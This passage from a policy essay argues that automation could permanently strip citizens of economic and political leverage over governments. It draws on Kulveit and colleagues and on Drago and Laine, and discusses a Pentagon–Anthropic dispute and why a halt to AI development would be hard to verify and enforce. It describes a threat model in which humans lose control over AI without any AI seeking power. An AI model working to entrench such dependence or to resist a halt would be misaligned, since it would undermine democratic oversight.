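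Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could eventually lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state, and would then have no means of getting it back. This would not require a coup or an AI that wants power. Each step can look sensible, as when a ministry automates its paperwork or an army replaces soldiers with drones. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on politics, and the rules they obtain speed up automation.

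Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), comparing such a state to one that depends on oil revenue. Governments with large oil revenues often spend little on their people and tolerate little opposition. The usual counterexample is Norway, which had a well-established democracy before it found oil, suggesting that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue. Pensioners are also difficult for the theory to explain, because they do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that governments respect pensioners' votes within a system that still depends on everyone else's work, and that no state has yet tried to run a democracy in which hardly anyone's work matters.

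The process has not gone far in the United States. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2024, and most of that came from people's work. A steady fall in this share would be one of the clearer signs that Kulveit and colleagues are right.

The argument also makes Anthropic's two limits matter beyond the contract. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and mass surveillance has until now required a great many people willing to carry it out. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove both checks. In an essay published a month before the deadline, Amodei had warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and asked democracies to rule out such uses. The Pentagon answered that the law already sets the limits, which is reassuring only as long as citizens have enough power to get the law changed or enforced.

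Voters could lose the power to make their government halt AI development, even if they kept the right to demand it. A finance ministry that drew a third of its revenue from AI companies would have a strong reason to let them continue, whatever the polls showed. Unlike a stock market crash, which is over in a year or two, this loss might be permanent.

### Using today's AI without building the next

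The main reply to all these worries is that a halt would leave existing systems running. An army, hospital or bank that relies on today's model does not need a newer one. Barnett, who rates dependence as difficult to reverse, recommends keeping existing systems in use because states would then give up less by agreeing to a halt.

The court record supports the reply on a technical point. A model installed on the Pentagon's systems does not change or degrade by itself, and the military can run it without the developer's help. To improve it, the developer has to train a replacement. A unit that was using Claude or ChatGPT before a halt could therefore keep using the same model. A halt would also remove the one risk that the government still claimed to fear from Anthropic, which was tampering with a future version.

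Military rivalry weakens the reply. In explaining why relying on one model had been a mistake, Michael gave the example of a supplier that "hadn't kept up with the frontier". On that view, the military needs a model at least as good as its enemies', and a fixed model becomes less useful whenever a rival's improves. In a joint halt, rivals would stop too, so their relative positions would not change. But each military would have to believe that the others had stopped, and military reliance on AI makes this harder to prove. The more chips a military keeps in secret data centers, the more it has to hide from inspectors. Barnett thinks states may be unwilling to include these chips in any count.

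The reply is even weaker when applied to investment. A hospital can keep using the model it has, but Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments make sense only if demand grows enormously, and better models are the main reason to expect that growth. Wider use of existing models could replace some of the lost growth, but lenders would not know in advance how much. The people who stand to lose from a halt to development are therefore mostly AI companies' investors, suppliers and employees, who are far fewer than AI users but much better organised.

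Using AI and developing it are also becoming harder to separate. A company that uses its model to write code and design experiments for the next one is doing both. A rule that exempted all use would let such work continue, but banning that work would require someone to monitor what people ask their models to do.

Armies and firms soon come to rely on each new model, and by the time governments act, the models in use may be too dangerous to leave running. The Pentagon spent seven months removing Claude even though several good substitutes were available. A government that had to withdraw every frontier model at once could replace them only with older, weaker models or with the people who used to do the work, if it still employed them.
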